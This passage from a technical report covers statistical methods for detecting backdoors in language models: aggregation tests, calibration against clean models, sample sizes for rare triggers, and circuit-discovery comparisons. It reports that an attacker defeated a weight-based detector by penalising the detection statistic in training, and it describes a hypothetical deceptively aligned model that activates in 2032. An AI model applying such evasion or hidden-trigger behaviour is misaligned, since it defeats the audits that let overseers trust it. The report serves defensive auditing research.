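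The Gaussian case shows why. Suppose the effects have mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, so that an affected score has variance $1+\sigma^2$. Put a threshold at $\sqrt{2q\log n}$, as in the analysis of higher criticism. About $n^{1-\beta-q/(1+\sigma^2)}$ affected scores exceed it, and the count of noise scores above it has a standard deviation of about $n^{(1-q)/2}$. The excess in standard deviations is $n$ to the power

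$$\tfrac12 - \beta + q\left(\tfrac12 - \frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}\right).$$

This is a straight line in $q$ that starts below zero, so if it becomes positive, it is highest at $q = 1$. That is the level of the largest noise score, which the max test uses, so lower thresholds add nothing. The condition for success is $\sigma^2 > \beta/(1-\beta)$. With 100 affected cells in a million, the standard deviation of the effects must therefore exceed 1.41. Equal effects are the special case in which the best evidence lies at an intermediate threshold.

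Li and Fithian's comparison of three tests is as follows, with "yes" where a test does asymptotically as well as possible.

| Distribution of effects | $\beta$ | Max | Higher criticism | Modified higher criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1/2 to 3/4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| All equal | 3/4 to 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gaussian | 1/2 to 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exponential | 1/2 to 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
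| Student's t | 1/2 to 1 | Yes | Yes | No |

Student's t has polynomial tails, meaning the chance of an effect larger than $x$ falls only as a power of $x$. Most effects are then negligible and a few are enormous. If on average three effects exceed the level of the largest noise score, Li and Fithian's formula gives the max test a power of 95%. Modified higher criticism ignores p-values below $1/n$, so it discards the scores that hold the evidence, and its power in the limit is no higher than its false-alarm rate. The original higher criticism keeps those p-values and behaves like the max test.

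Their simulations with 50,000 scores support this. With exponential-tailed effects and $\beta$ above 0.5, the max test and higher criticism had similar power and the modified version had very little. With $\beta$ at 0.3 or below, the chi-square test (the sum of squares) was the most powerful and the max test was the least. Li and Fithian also tried a hybrid test that rejects the null hypothesis if either the max or the sum of squares passes its 2.5% cut-off. It matched or beat higher criticism at every level of sparsity. They observe that when higher criticism does beat the max test, the effects are usually dense enough for the chi-square test to beat both.

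The theorem does not establish whether a backdoor's effects vary in this way, so that has to be tested empirically. A trigger phrase appears in different passages, and the attacker's answer may already be fairly likely in some of them, which would make the scores uneven. A backdoor that always forces the same output might produce nearly equal scores. Even then, the auditor would lose little by using the max, since the earlier estimates for a million cells put it within about 0.3 noise units of higher criticism when 100 or 1,000 cells are affected.

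### Correlated scores

Li and Fithian also argue for the max test because very slight correlations between scores can make higher criticism raise far too many false alarms. A Bonferroni-corrected max test keeps its guarantee on the false-alarm rate under any dependence between scores.

Even a very small correlation can cause many false alarms. Suppose every pair among a million harmless cells has a correlation of 0.0001. The number of scores above zero then varies about eight times as much as it would under independence. With a cut-off of 3.3, higher criticism would give a false alarm about a third of the time from the threshold at zero alone. The signed sum would vary ten times as much as assumed and give false alarms 43% of the time. The variance of the sum of squares would barely change, because it depends on the squares of the correlations. The stronger correlations within a passage would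 affect it too, however.

The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when scores are strongly correlated. If the million cells came from 1,000 passages and all the cells in a passage were perfectly correlated, there would be only 1,000 separate scores, and a threshold of 3.89 would be enough instead of 5.33. The higher threshold makes the test somewhat less sensitive, but that is a smaller problem than flagging harmless models.

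Li and Fithian also value the max test for its transparency, since every rejection can be traced to one large score. The Bonferroni correction holds however the scores depend on each other, but only if each individual p-value is valid. For the max test, that requires knowing the extreme tail of the distribution of ordinary scores.

### Heavy tails in ordinary scores

Li and Fithian consider heavy-tailed effects, which help the max test. Heavy tails in the ordinary scores hurt it, because harmless outliers then rank highest.

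The available measurements suggest that a few harmless components score far above the rest. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) scored the components of Qwen3-4B on choices between short-term and long-term options. The highest scores were concentrated in a few layers, with a sharp peak at layer 24 and a second at layers 31 to 35. Activation patching, which measures effects directly, put four components clearly ahead of the rest, three of them in those same layers, so the high scores reflect how the model ordinarily makes the choice. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found something similar in the name-completion task, where only six connections outside the known circuit scored beyond ±0.25. A max rule applied to such data would mostly flag components that the model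 uses for its normal work.

Activations have extreme outliers too. Chen, Tian and colleagues ran 5,000 text samples through 27 open models (*Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, 2026). In Qwen3-8B the largest activation was 17,664, against a median size of 3.14 for the same token. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 it was 696,320, against 31.2. Of the 24 models in their main analysis, 20 had at least one activation that was above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median for its token. Repeated samples of 1,000 texts gave similar maxima, so the peaks were not due to a few unusual texts.

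Such an activation need not produce a large attribution score. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), these values sit at a single token position and hardly change from input to input. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the difference between two activations, so a value that is nearly the same on both prompts mostly cancels. It would not cancel if the auditor used zero as the replacement value. Even with a matched prompt, a 1% change in an activation of 17,664 is 177, more than 50 times the median activation. The same few coordinates are responsible every time, so the auditor can at least list them in advance and treat them separately.

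Milder departures from the Gaussian are enough to make a max test unreliable. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the largest values in heavy-tailed layers reached 8 or 9 standard deviations, above the Gaussian threshold of 5.3 for a million scores.

Suppose that ordinary scores follow Student's t with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. Among a million of them, about 1,350 would exceed the max's cut-off of 5.3, and the auditor would have to raise that cut-off to about 160 to bring the false-alarm rate back to 5%. The signed sum would keep its cut-off of 1.645, because the sum of many such scores is still close to Gaussian. The max would still be the better choice for a single affected cell, where it would need an effect of about 160 and the signed sum would need one of 1,645. But the signed sum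 would become the better choice at about ten affected cells, compared with several hundred under Gaussian noise. The sum of squares would not help, because the squared scores have infinite variance and a few of them dominate the total. The choice between sum and max therefore depends on the tail of the ordinary scores as much as on the number of affected cells.

One remedy is to divide each component's scores by their usual spread on ordinary text, so that a component that always scores highly no longer ranks first. This doesn't help with a harmless component that is barely active on nearly all text and very active on a few passages.

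Another option is to replace scores by their ranks or signs. Feng (2026), in *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions*, develops sign-based tests for heavy-tailed data, and the tests in *Rank-based Maxsum test for high dimensional regression coefficient* (2026) remain valid even when the noise has no finite variance. Ranks and signs limit how much any one observation can count. Each effect in these statistical problems shows up in many observations, but a backdoor in an audit may appear on three inputs in 10,000, so the same limit would suppress the evidence along with the outliers.

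### Estimating the null distribution

If no formula describes the ordinary scores, the auditor can generate examples of them. Run the whole analysis on $B$ systems that are known to lack the mechanism, and count how many give a statistic at least as large as the observed one. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

The added 1 counts the observed system as a member of the comparison group and keeps the p-value from being zero. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses this formula to prevent false findings in neural networks like those in the brain-scanning study it is named after, where uncorrected tests found responses to social situations in a dead salmon. The choice of comparison system can reverse a finding. Simple classifiers trained on the internal states of the language model BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews at every layer far better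 than guessing would. But at no layer did they do significantly better than the same classifiers trained on 100 randomly reinitialized copies of BERT.

As with reference scores, the number of clean models limits how small the p-value can be, so a Bonferroni correction over 100,000 components would require about two million clean models. The auditor can avoid this by computing one test statistic for each model, the largest score in the entire audit. Then 19 clean models are enough for a test at the 5% level. The suspect model fails if its largest score exceeds all of theirs. Each model's largest score already reflects the correlations and heavy tails in its scores, so the auditor needn't describe either. The test assumes that the suspect model, if harmless, would resemble the clean models, so they should share its architecture and have similar training. With only four clean models, the p-value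 can't fall below 0.2.

An auditor can also use the same runs to estimate the false discovery rate. *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (2026) does this for a search through climate data. It repeats the full search on 100 shuffled datasets and takes the average number of findings as the number to expect by chance. If clean models average 12 components above a threshold and the suspect model has 15, the auditor would expect about 80% of the suspect's flagged components to be ordinary.

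Shuffling is less useful when the auditor has only one model, because rearranging a component's scores among its cells doesn't change their sum or maximum. A shuffle can test only an association, such as whether high scores coincide with a particular candidate phrase. The auditor would then shuffle the phrase labels among whole passages rather than single tokens, because tokens in the same passage are correlated. The climate study takes the same precaution by shuffling whole winters.

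### Combining sum and max tests

Statisticians have closely studied combinations like Li and Fithian's hybrid because, under the null, the sum and max statistics become independent as the number of scores grows. *A Note on the Finite-Exceedance Dependence Principle for Sum-Maximum Asymptotic Independence* (Shi, 2026) attributes this to the sum depending on many moderate values and the maximum on a few extreme ones. The proof removes the extreme cells from the sum. If the cells are independent, the remaining sum is unrelated to the removed cells, and removing them hardly changes the total. Among a million Gaussian scores, the largest contributes about 0.005 standard deviations to the signed sum and 0.02 to the sum of squares.

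There are three common ways to merge the p-values $p_S$ and $p_M$ of the sum and max tests:

- Minimum: reject if the smaller p-value is below $1-\sqrt{1-\alpha}$, which is 0.0253 for $\alpha = 0.05$. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Asymptotic Independence of the Sum and Maximum of Dependent Random Variables*, use this rule.
- Fisher: compare $-2\log p_S - 2\log p_M$ with a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom, whose 5% cut-off is 9.49. Chen, Liang and Feng (2022), in *Asymptotic Independence of the Quadratic form and Maximum of Independent Random Variables*, choose this one.
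- Cauchy: average $\tan\{\pi(\tfrac12 - p_S)\}$ and $\tan\{\pi(\tfrac12 - p_M)\}$, and compare the result with a standard Cauchy distribution, whose 5% cut-off is 6.31.

The rules differ in how they treat two moderate p-values and one small one, as these combined p-values show.

| $p_S$ | $p_M$ | Minimum | Fisher | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.059 | 0.078 | 0.059 |
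| 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.078 | 0.012 | 0.040 |

Fisher's rule is most sensitive when the tests agree. A backdoor that acts in only a handful of cells barely changes the sum, so the minimum and Cauchy rules suit it better. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection and Inference for High-Dimensional Distributions* (2026) uses a weighted Cauchy average, which would let an auditor who expects a rare mechanism give more weight to the max.

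Combining two tests with the minimum rule means running each at roughly half the false-alarm rate, which for a million cells raises the required effects only slightly. Assuming the tests are independent makes little difference here, since the cut-off is 0.0253 with that assumption and 0.025 without it, using Bonferroni. Fisher's rule depends much more on independence, because it treats two small p-values as separate pieces of evidence.

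That independence between the highest score and the sum is doubtful for attribution scores. Feng, Jiang and colleagues prove it for correlated Gaussian scores if no pair is too closely correlated and each score has appreciable correlations with only a few others. Shi warns that having few correlated neighbours isn't enough, since those neighbours may account for much of the total variance or become large just when the extreme score occurs. In an audit, one garbled passage could break the independence by producing both the highest score and a large part of the sum.

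Heavy tails can also break the independence between the sum and the largest score, because the largest score dominates the sum when the variance is infinite. Chen and colleagues allow polynomial tails, but if the number of scores grows as the square of the number of observations behind each one, they require a finite moment of some order above six. Student's t with three degrees of freedom has finite moments only of orders below three. In one set of simulations by Feng and colleagues with that distribution, the combined test still gave false alarms 4.0% to 5.9% of the time, against a target of 5%. However, each of their scores was based on an average over 100 or 200 observations, which thins the tails considerably, while an attribution cell is a single observation.

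Merging p-values cannot correct an error in one of them. If a Gaussian formula makes the max test's p-value far too small, the combined test will also give a false alarm. An auditor with enough clean models can calibrate the combined test directly by computing the merged statistic on each clean model and checking where the suspect model's value falls among the results.

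## How many inputs an audit needs when the trigger is rare

A test can respond to a trigger only if some of the audit's inputs contain it. Suppose a fraction $q$ of inputs carries the trigger and the auditor draws $N$ of them independently. Each draw misses with probability $1-q$, so the sample includes at least one triggered input with probability

$$1-(1-q)^N.$$

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) derives that if a fraction $q$ of inputs contain the trigger, an auditor needs about $\ln(1/\eta)/q$ inputs to keep the chance of missing it below $\eta$. If the trigger appears in one input in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 has a 63% chance of including it at least once, and a sample of 30,000 has a 95% chance.

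The same formula gives an upper bound on the trigger's frequency $q$ when an audit finds nothing. Suppose the backdoor's behaviour would be obvious if it occurred, and none of the $N$ inputs produced it. Setting $(1-q)^N = 0.05$ and using $\ln(1-q) \approx -q$ gives $q \approx 3/N$, so with 95% confidence the trigger appears in fewer than about 3 of every $N$ inputs. If 10,000 inputs don't produce the behaviour, the auditor can rule out, at that confidence level, a trigger that appears more often than about 3 times in 10,000.

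That bound holds only when deployment inputs resemble the audit's, and an attacker who knows the phrase can put it in every prompt after deployment. Srivastava uses separate trigger rates for evaluation and deployment, and proves a lower bound on the error of any estimate of deployment risk. If the trigger appears in one evaluation input in 10,000 but in half of deployment inputs, and always causes harm, an evaluator with 1,000 inputs will in the worst case misjudge the rate of harm in deployment by at least 0.11 on average. Picking each query after seeing the earlier answers may not help. If the set of triggers is random and the model behaves normally on all other inputs, $N$ queries chosen this way still hit a trigger with probability at most $Nq$.

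For a specific phrase, $q$ can be far too small for sampling to find it. If text consisted of random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, a fixed three-token phrase would have probability $(10^{-5})^3 = 10^{-15}$ of appearing at a given position, and the auditor would need about 3 quadrillion tokens for a 95% chance of seeing it. Khilar's phrase "Quartz ledger:" has four tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152, so the same calculation gives a probability of about $1.7 \times 10^{-19}$. Real text is not random, so some phrases would appear much more often.

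### Averages and maxima at one trigger in 10,000 inputs

Suppose the trigger appears in one of every 10,000 inputs and adds 10 to one component's score on those inputs. There are 100,000 components, and each gets one score per input, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1.

Averaging dilutes the effect to $10 \times 10^{-4} = 0.001$ noise units. The standard error of the average is $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the shift is $0.001\sqrt{N}$ standard errors. The corrected cut-off for 100,000 components is 4.89 standard errors, or roughly 5. The expected shift reaches 5 standard errors when $\sqrt{N} = 5{,}000$, or $N = 25$ million. With that many inputs, the auditor would detect the component only half the time, because noise is equally likely to push the average above or below the threshold. A 95% chance of detection requires about 44 million inputs.

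Taking the maximum score works only if the sample includes the trigger, and a 95% chance of that requires about 30,000 inputs. With 100,000 components, there are 3 billion scores to test. The Bonferroni correction allows each a false-alarm probability of $0.05/(3 \times 10^9)$, or 1.7 in 100 billion, which corresponds to a Gaussian threshold of about 6.6. A triggered score averages 10 and falls below 6.6 less than once in 2,000 times, so a miss would almost always happen because the sample contained no trigger.

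The advantage depends heavily on the size of the effect. This table gives the number of inputs needed for an even chance of detection.

| Effect (noise units) | Average | Sum of squares | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 million | 500,000 | 7,000 |
| 5 | 100 million | 8 million | 270,000 |
| 3 | 278 million | 62 million | about 20 trillion |

With an effect of 3, a triggered score passes the threshold only if its own noise is extremely high, and adding inputs raises the threshold further. An auditor with a huge sample and a weak effect should prefer a sum, because a trigger with a fixed frequency becomes less sparse, in the earlier theory's sense, as the audit grows. The number of affected scores, $qN$, exceeds $\sqrt{N}$ once $N$ passes $1/q^2$, which is 100 million in this example.

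Scoring each token position separately again favours the max. If every input has 1,000 positions and the effect occurs at one of them, the threshold for 30,000 inputs rises only to about 7.6, which an effect of 10 still easily exceeds. Averaging over all positions would require 25 billion inputs. But both figures for the max assume Gaussian noise. If ordinary scores followed the heavy-tailed Student's t distribution used earlier, with three degrees of freedom, the threshold for 3 billion scores would be about 2,300, and the max would not detect an effect of 10. Averaging would still need roughly 25 million inputs.

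### When no input contains the trigger

If $q$ is zero, the chance of including the trigger is zero for every $N$, and no rule based on activity in the sample can work. A larger sample helps only if it comes from a different source. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) describes a deceptively aligned model (one that only appears to share its developers' aims) that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. An audit that uses only today's text could miss this behavior however many inputs it includes.

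The exceptions are scores that can register a mechanism while it is inactive. The gradient by itself is one, since it can be large even for a component that is off. An auditor can also switch the component on artificially and measure the result. Neither method shows whether any real input would activate the component, and a network may contain many harmless components that rarely activate. The gradient can also miss a mechanism that needs two components at once. If the output depends on the product $a_1a_2$ and both are zero, the gradient with respect to each is zero.

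An auditor can also attribute an output that the model did not produce, such as the score of a different class, even when the images are clean.

Weights are the third source of evidence. Khilar's method measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the early layers' response to each of the 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary. The raw measurements are nearly useless because two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model rank the tokens similarly, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore expresses each token's measurement in standard deviations above its average in clean fine-tunes. For the model with the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, "ledger" scores highest. The method needs no triggered text because it scores every token in the vocabulary.

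An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Khilar trained eight models with the detection statistic added to the training objective as a penalty. The method failed on all eight, although the backdoors still worked every time. In each model, the trigger token still ranked first at some individual place in the weights, but the method reports the largest score over all places, and another token scored higher elsewhere. The experiments also cover only small models, none much above a billion parameters.

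### Estimating behaviour too rare to sample

Related research tries to estimate how often a model will do something that a random sample probably won't include. If a behaviour has a probability well below $1/N$, $N$ random inputs usually contain no example of it, and counting examples gives an estimated rate of zero. The methods from this research require the researcher to specify the behaviour in advance, which an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor may be unable to do.

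Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a small transformer's top prediction is a particular token when inputs are drawn from a specified distribution. The models had one, two or four layers, and the chosen tokens had probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. They took the true values from $2^{32}$ random inputs, about 4.3 billion, and gave each method a budget of $2^{16}$, or 65,536, runs of the model.

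One of their approaches was importance sampling. Instead of drawing inputs from the specified distribution $p$, the researcher draws them from another distribution $g$ that makes the target token more likely, and corrects for the change:

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{p(x_i)}{g(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{input } x_i \text{ produces the token}].$$

An input that $g$ makes 1,000 times more likely therefore counts for one-thousandth as much. The method still has to find inputs that produce the token.

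The other approach extrapolates from activations and doesn't require an input that produces the target token. Quadratic logit decomposition splits each final-layer activation into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then combines every such part with every remainder. From 65,536 activations it makes 4.3 billion combinations, some of which may produce the token even if no sampled input did. The calculation assumes the two parts are independent.

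Wu and Hilton found importance sampling more accurate than extrapolation, and both more accurate than plain sampling. But Parulekar and Liu (2026) got worse results on the same benchmark in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Importance sampling often gave exactly zero for the rarest tokens, and the decomposition overestimated their probabilities. They point out that Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which would not be available in practice.

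Parulekar and Liu propose multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If $s$ measures how close an activation is to producing the target token, and $L_1 < \dots < L_K$ are increasingly demanding thresholds, with $L_0 = -\infty$, then

$$P(s \ge L_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1}).$$

The algorithm breaks a rare event into steps that are each easy to estimate. For example, nine steps with a probability of one in ten each give $10^{-9}$. At each level, it keeps the activations above the threshold, copies them and perturbs the copies. It was less biased than the decomposition, but some of its estimates were far too low, and the activations it reaches may not correspond to any real text. A cautious auditor might prefer the decomposition because it tends to overestimate the probability.

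Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply splitting to prompts instead, so they need only the model's responses. They estimated the probability of extremely long outputs from 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. These probabilities are for an artificial distribution of prompts, so they don't estimate how often users would see such outputs.

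Splitting works if inputs can come progressively closer to the behaviour. A backdoor that requires an exact phrase may not allow this, because the method might not distinguish a prompt with half of the phrase from a prompt with none of it. Khilar thinks that training a model on one trigger probably makes close variants activate the backdoor too, which would help guide the search, but only once it is already near the phrase.

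Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast risks at deployment from a smaller evaluation. For each query they measure the elicitation probability $p$, the chance that a response shows the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample, suggests that for high scores the logarithm of the fraction of queries above $\psi$ is close to a straight line:

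$$\log P(\text{score} > \psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

The method fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it. Suppose the elicitation probability is $10^{-6}$ at the top 1% of queries and $10^{-5}$ at the top 0.1%. The size of the exponent has fallen from 6 to 5, and the method assumes that it is multiplied by 5/6 again with each further tenfold increase in queries. At the top 0.001%, which is two such increases later, the forecast is $10^{-3.47}$, or about 0.0003.

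In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

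The forecasts assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that the highest observed scores belong to the same tail as the higher scores that deployment will produce. A backdoor could violate the second assumption even if the first held. Elicitation probabilities might be tiny and vary smoothly across ordinary queries, then jump to nearly 1 on any query with the trigger. The ten highest scores from ordinary queries would contain no information about that jump.

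In later work, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the individual probabilities using importance sampling with a version of the model steered toward harmful answers. They can estimate a probability of about $10^{-4}$ from 500 responses, and generally need 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling does. Such estimates are needed because a model's most likely response can hide harmful ones. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took only its most likely response, but to 74% when they sampled 10,000 responses per request. The method finds rare responses to a known query, but an auditor looking for a backdoor may not know which query triggers it, even if that query always produces the same response.

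*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) instead varies the inputs and repeatedly shifts its sampling distribution toward the ones the model fails on. For error rates between 0.01% and 0.1%, its estimates have a relative standard error of about 1%. Plain sampling would need about 100 million inputs to match that precision at an error rate of 0.01%. But the procedure has to observe some failures before it can shift toward them.

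Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* aims for estimates that need no example of the behaviour, which would suit a backdoor better. This is sometimes possible. For example, nobody knows how to find an input that the hash function SHA-256 maps to a chosen 256-bit value, but $2^{-256}$ is a sensible estimate of the probability that a random input does so. For neural networks, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) approximates how activations are distributed at each layer, using the weights rather than sampled inputs. For events with a probability below one over the number of samples, this was more accurate than every sampling method tested, and answering "zero" was more accurate than plain sampling. However, those networks had random weights and therefore no planted mechanism, and the approximation might not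 capture one.

### Recognizing a triggered input

The problem changes if a defender only has to judge an input that has already arrived. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from a class $\mathcal{F}$, where each function labels every input 0 or 1.
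2. Chance selects the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class, which must differ from $f$ at $x^*$ but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and has to tell which.

With unlimited computation, the highest probability of success that the defender can guarantee is

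$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon)\right).$$

The VC dimension, $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})$, measures the flexibility of the class as the size of the largest set of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The symbol $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The defender can do much better than guessing only if the trigger is rare compared with $1/\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})$. This condition is demanding for large neural networks because their VC dimension generally grows with the number of parameters.

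Rarity therefore helps this defender, although it hurts an auditor trying to find the trigger. The defender takes about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs, labels them with the function it received, and learns from these examples to predict the label of the suspicious input. By the formula for including a trigger, a sample of this size contains no altered inputs at least about 80% of the time, so the prediction usually reflects the original function. The defender repeats this with new samples and rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the label the function gives it.

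The proof also depends on the trigger being chosen at random, because attackers who could pick their own could too easily make an undetectable backdoor. The general strategy takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists for any efficiently learnable class but that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, none exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits.

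For small decision trees, they found a much faster defence that needs no samples. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input, and the last answer leads to a leaf that gives the label. If inputs are uniformly random, a leaf reached after 30 distinct questions applies to only one input in $2^{30}$, about a billion. The defender rejects any input that reaches an unusually deep leaf. Auditors of neural networks would like similar evidence, where the structure itself shows that a behaviour is rare, but no comparably simple measure of depth is available for a general neural network.

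Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant some backdoors that no efficient method can detect without a suspicious input to examine, even with full access to the weights. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that this result doesn't extend to attackers who can only poison the labels of training data. If ordinary training can teach a model to recognize the trigger from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can run the same training and learn to recognize it too. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, both the attacker and the defender could learn a trigger rule based on one secret position, but neither did better than chance when the rule was as hard to learn as a cryptographic problem.

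This result assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger, and Kaneko notes that access to the weights doesn't provide them. If the attacker used 250 triggered examples and the trigger appears in one ordinary input in 10,000, the defender would have to collect about 2.5 million inputs to get 250 triggered ones, and would still have to identify them.

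## Measured effects of pooling scores in language-model circuits

The comparisons of aggregation rules earlier in this report used invented or simulated scores. A few experiments on real networks have changed the rule and measured the effect. None involved a backdoor, and most studied tasks that the model performs on every prompt in the sample, such as completing a sentence with the right name. These experiments are therefore better evidence about effects at a few positions than about effects on a few inputs.

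### Pooling over positions

To learn how a network performs a task, researchers often look for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that can do the task without the rest of the network. A connection, or edge, carries one component's output to a later component. Attribution patching can score edges as well as components, by multiplying the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* builds a circuit from the $k$ edges with the largest absolute scores. Each edge gets one score, which combines its scores at the different token positions in the prompt.

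*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) uses toy diagrams to illustrate two ways that summing an edge's scores across positions can misrank it. In the diagram of cancellation, an edge has the highest score at any position, 100 at the first, but ranks last because scores of the opposite sign at other positions bring its sum close to zero. In the diagram of overestimation, the edge with the highest single score acts at only one position, and edges with lower scores at many positions outrank it. For example, an edge that scores 100 once would rank below an edge that scores 30 at each of ten positions.

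To measure both effects, they ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on the name-completion task under three rules. All three rules add up the results over examples, but they combine positions within an example differently:

- Absolute sum: add the absolute scores at all positions.
- Signed sum: add the scores with their signs, then take the absolute value of the total.
- Max: take the largest absolute score at any position.

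The table gives the share of top-ranked edges that changed when another rule replaced the absolute sum. The controls show how much a ranking changed when the rule stayed the same but the sample of prompts changed.

| Edges compared | Signed sum | Control | Max | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

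Changing the rule replaced about one in six of the top 1% of edges, more than four times as many as changing the sample did. It also changed the order more, with a rank correlation of only 0.76 to 0.77 between rules, compared with about 0.98 between samples.

These figures show that the rankings differ, but not which one is right. The signed sum estimates the effect of patching every position at once, so a total near zero can be correct. It is misleading only for someone who wants to know whether the edge matters at a single position, such as an auditor looking for a hidden mechanism.

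A typical prompt in this task has about 14 tokens, so an edge's absolute sum can be at most about 14 times its max. In a 1,000-token passage it could be 1,000 times the max, so the rules' results could differ much more. The experiment doesn't show whether the same is true for rare inputs, because every rule it tested summed over examples.

### Scoring each position separately

Haklay and colleagues propose giving each edge a separate score at each position. Attention makes this harder because it moves information between positions. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector at each position. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and earlier ones to set its attention weights, then outputs the weighted sum of the values. Position-aware edge attribution patching replaces one query, key or value at a time, recomputes the head's output, and multiplies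 the change by the gradient at that output. With this method, a name-completion prompt has about 593,000 edges on average in GPT-2 small and 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B.

The algorithm builds the circuit backward from the model's final output. At each step, it adds the edge with the highest absolute score among those that lead into the circuit so far. It then discards any part with no path from the input. To test the result, Haklay and colleagues ablate all edges outside the circuit and check how often the circuit's top prediction matches the full model's.

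One of their tasks uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where the model should continue with a later year. They used 500 prompts to find circuits and 500 to evaluate them. Position-aware circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary ones and were about as faithful. Part of this reduction comes from how edges are counted, because an ordinary circuit has to include an edge at every position even if it is needed at only one. They also found smaller circuits for name completion in both models.

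The prompts about years all have the same number of tokens, so a given position has the same role in each. For prompts of varying length, Haklay and colleagues use a schema that divides every prompt into the same labelled spans, so "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another would both be labelled as the subject. They add up an edge's scores within each span and then average over examples.

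Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, wrote some of the schemas. These worked about as well as human-written ones if the researchers also marked the tokens that mattered most to the model under study. With the marks, Claude separated the last two digits of the starting year, which determine which years count as correct, instead of putting all four digits in one span.

A schema would be hard to use in a backdoor audit because all examples must contain the same spans in the same order. Haklay and colleagues had to split the name-completion prompts into two datasets because the order of the names varies. Ordinary text has no such shared structure, and a trigger phrase could appear anywhere in it. But an auditor can compute a separate score for each position without a schema and take the maximum over positions in each passage.

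Haklay and colleagues also chose prompts on which Llama-3-8B follows a gender stereotype and links a pronoun to the wrong person. Small circuits often gave the correct answer on these prompts, and the biased answer became more common as the circuits grew. The highest-ranked edges were therefore not enough to reproduce the bias, even though the full model gave the biased answer on every prompt. Haklay and colleagues suggest that some components may support both answers.

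A circuit that reproduces a behaviour may still leave out most of the mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues split a language model into small pieces. After "The princess lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They found six pieces that gave "her" a probability of 0.895 with everything else switched off. But when they searched for the most damaging way to switch other pieces partly back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. In the same test, a circuit of 150 pieces gave "her" a probability of 0.443. An auditor who found six such pieces for a backdoor could wrongly conclude that they were the whole mechanism.

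### Components that attribution patching underestimates

If the individual scores miss an effect, no rule for combining them can recover it. Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching with exact patching in language models of up to 12 billion parameters and identified two common causes of such misses.

One is saturated attention. Attention weights lie between 0 and 1 and change very little near either end. When only one key changes, the weight on its position is an S-shaped function of the match between that key and the query:

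$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

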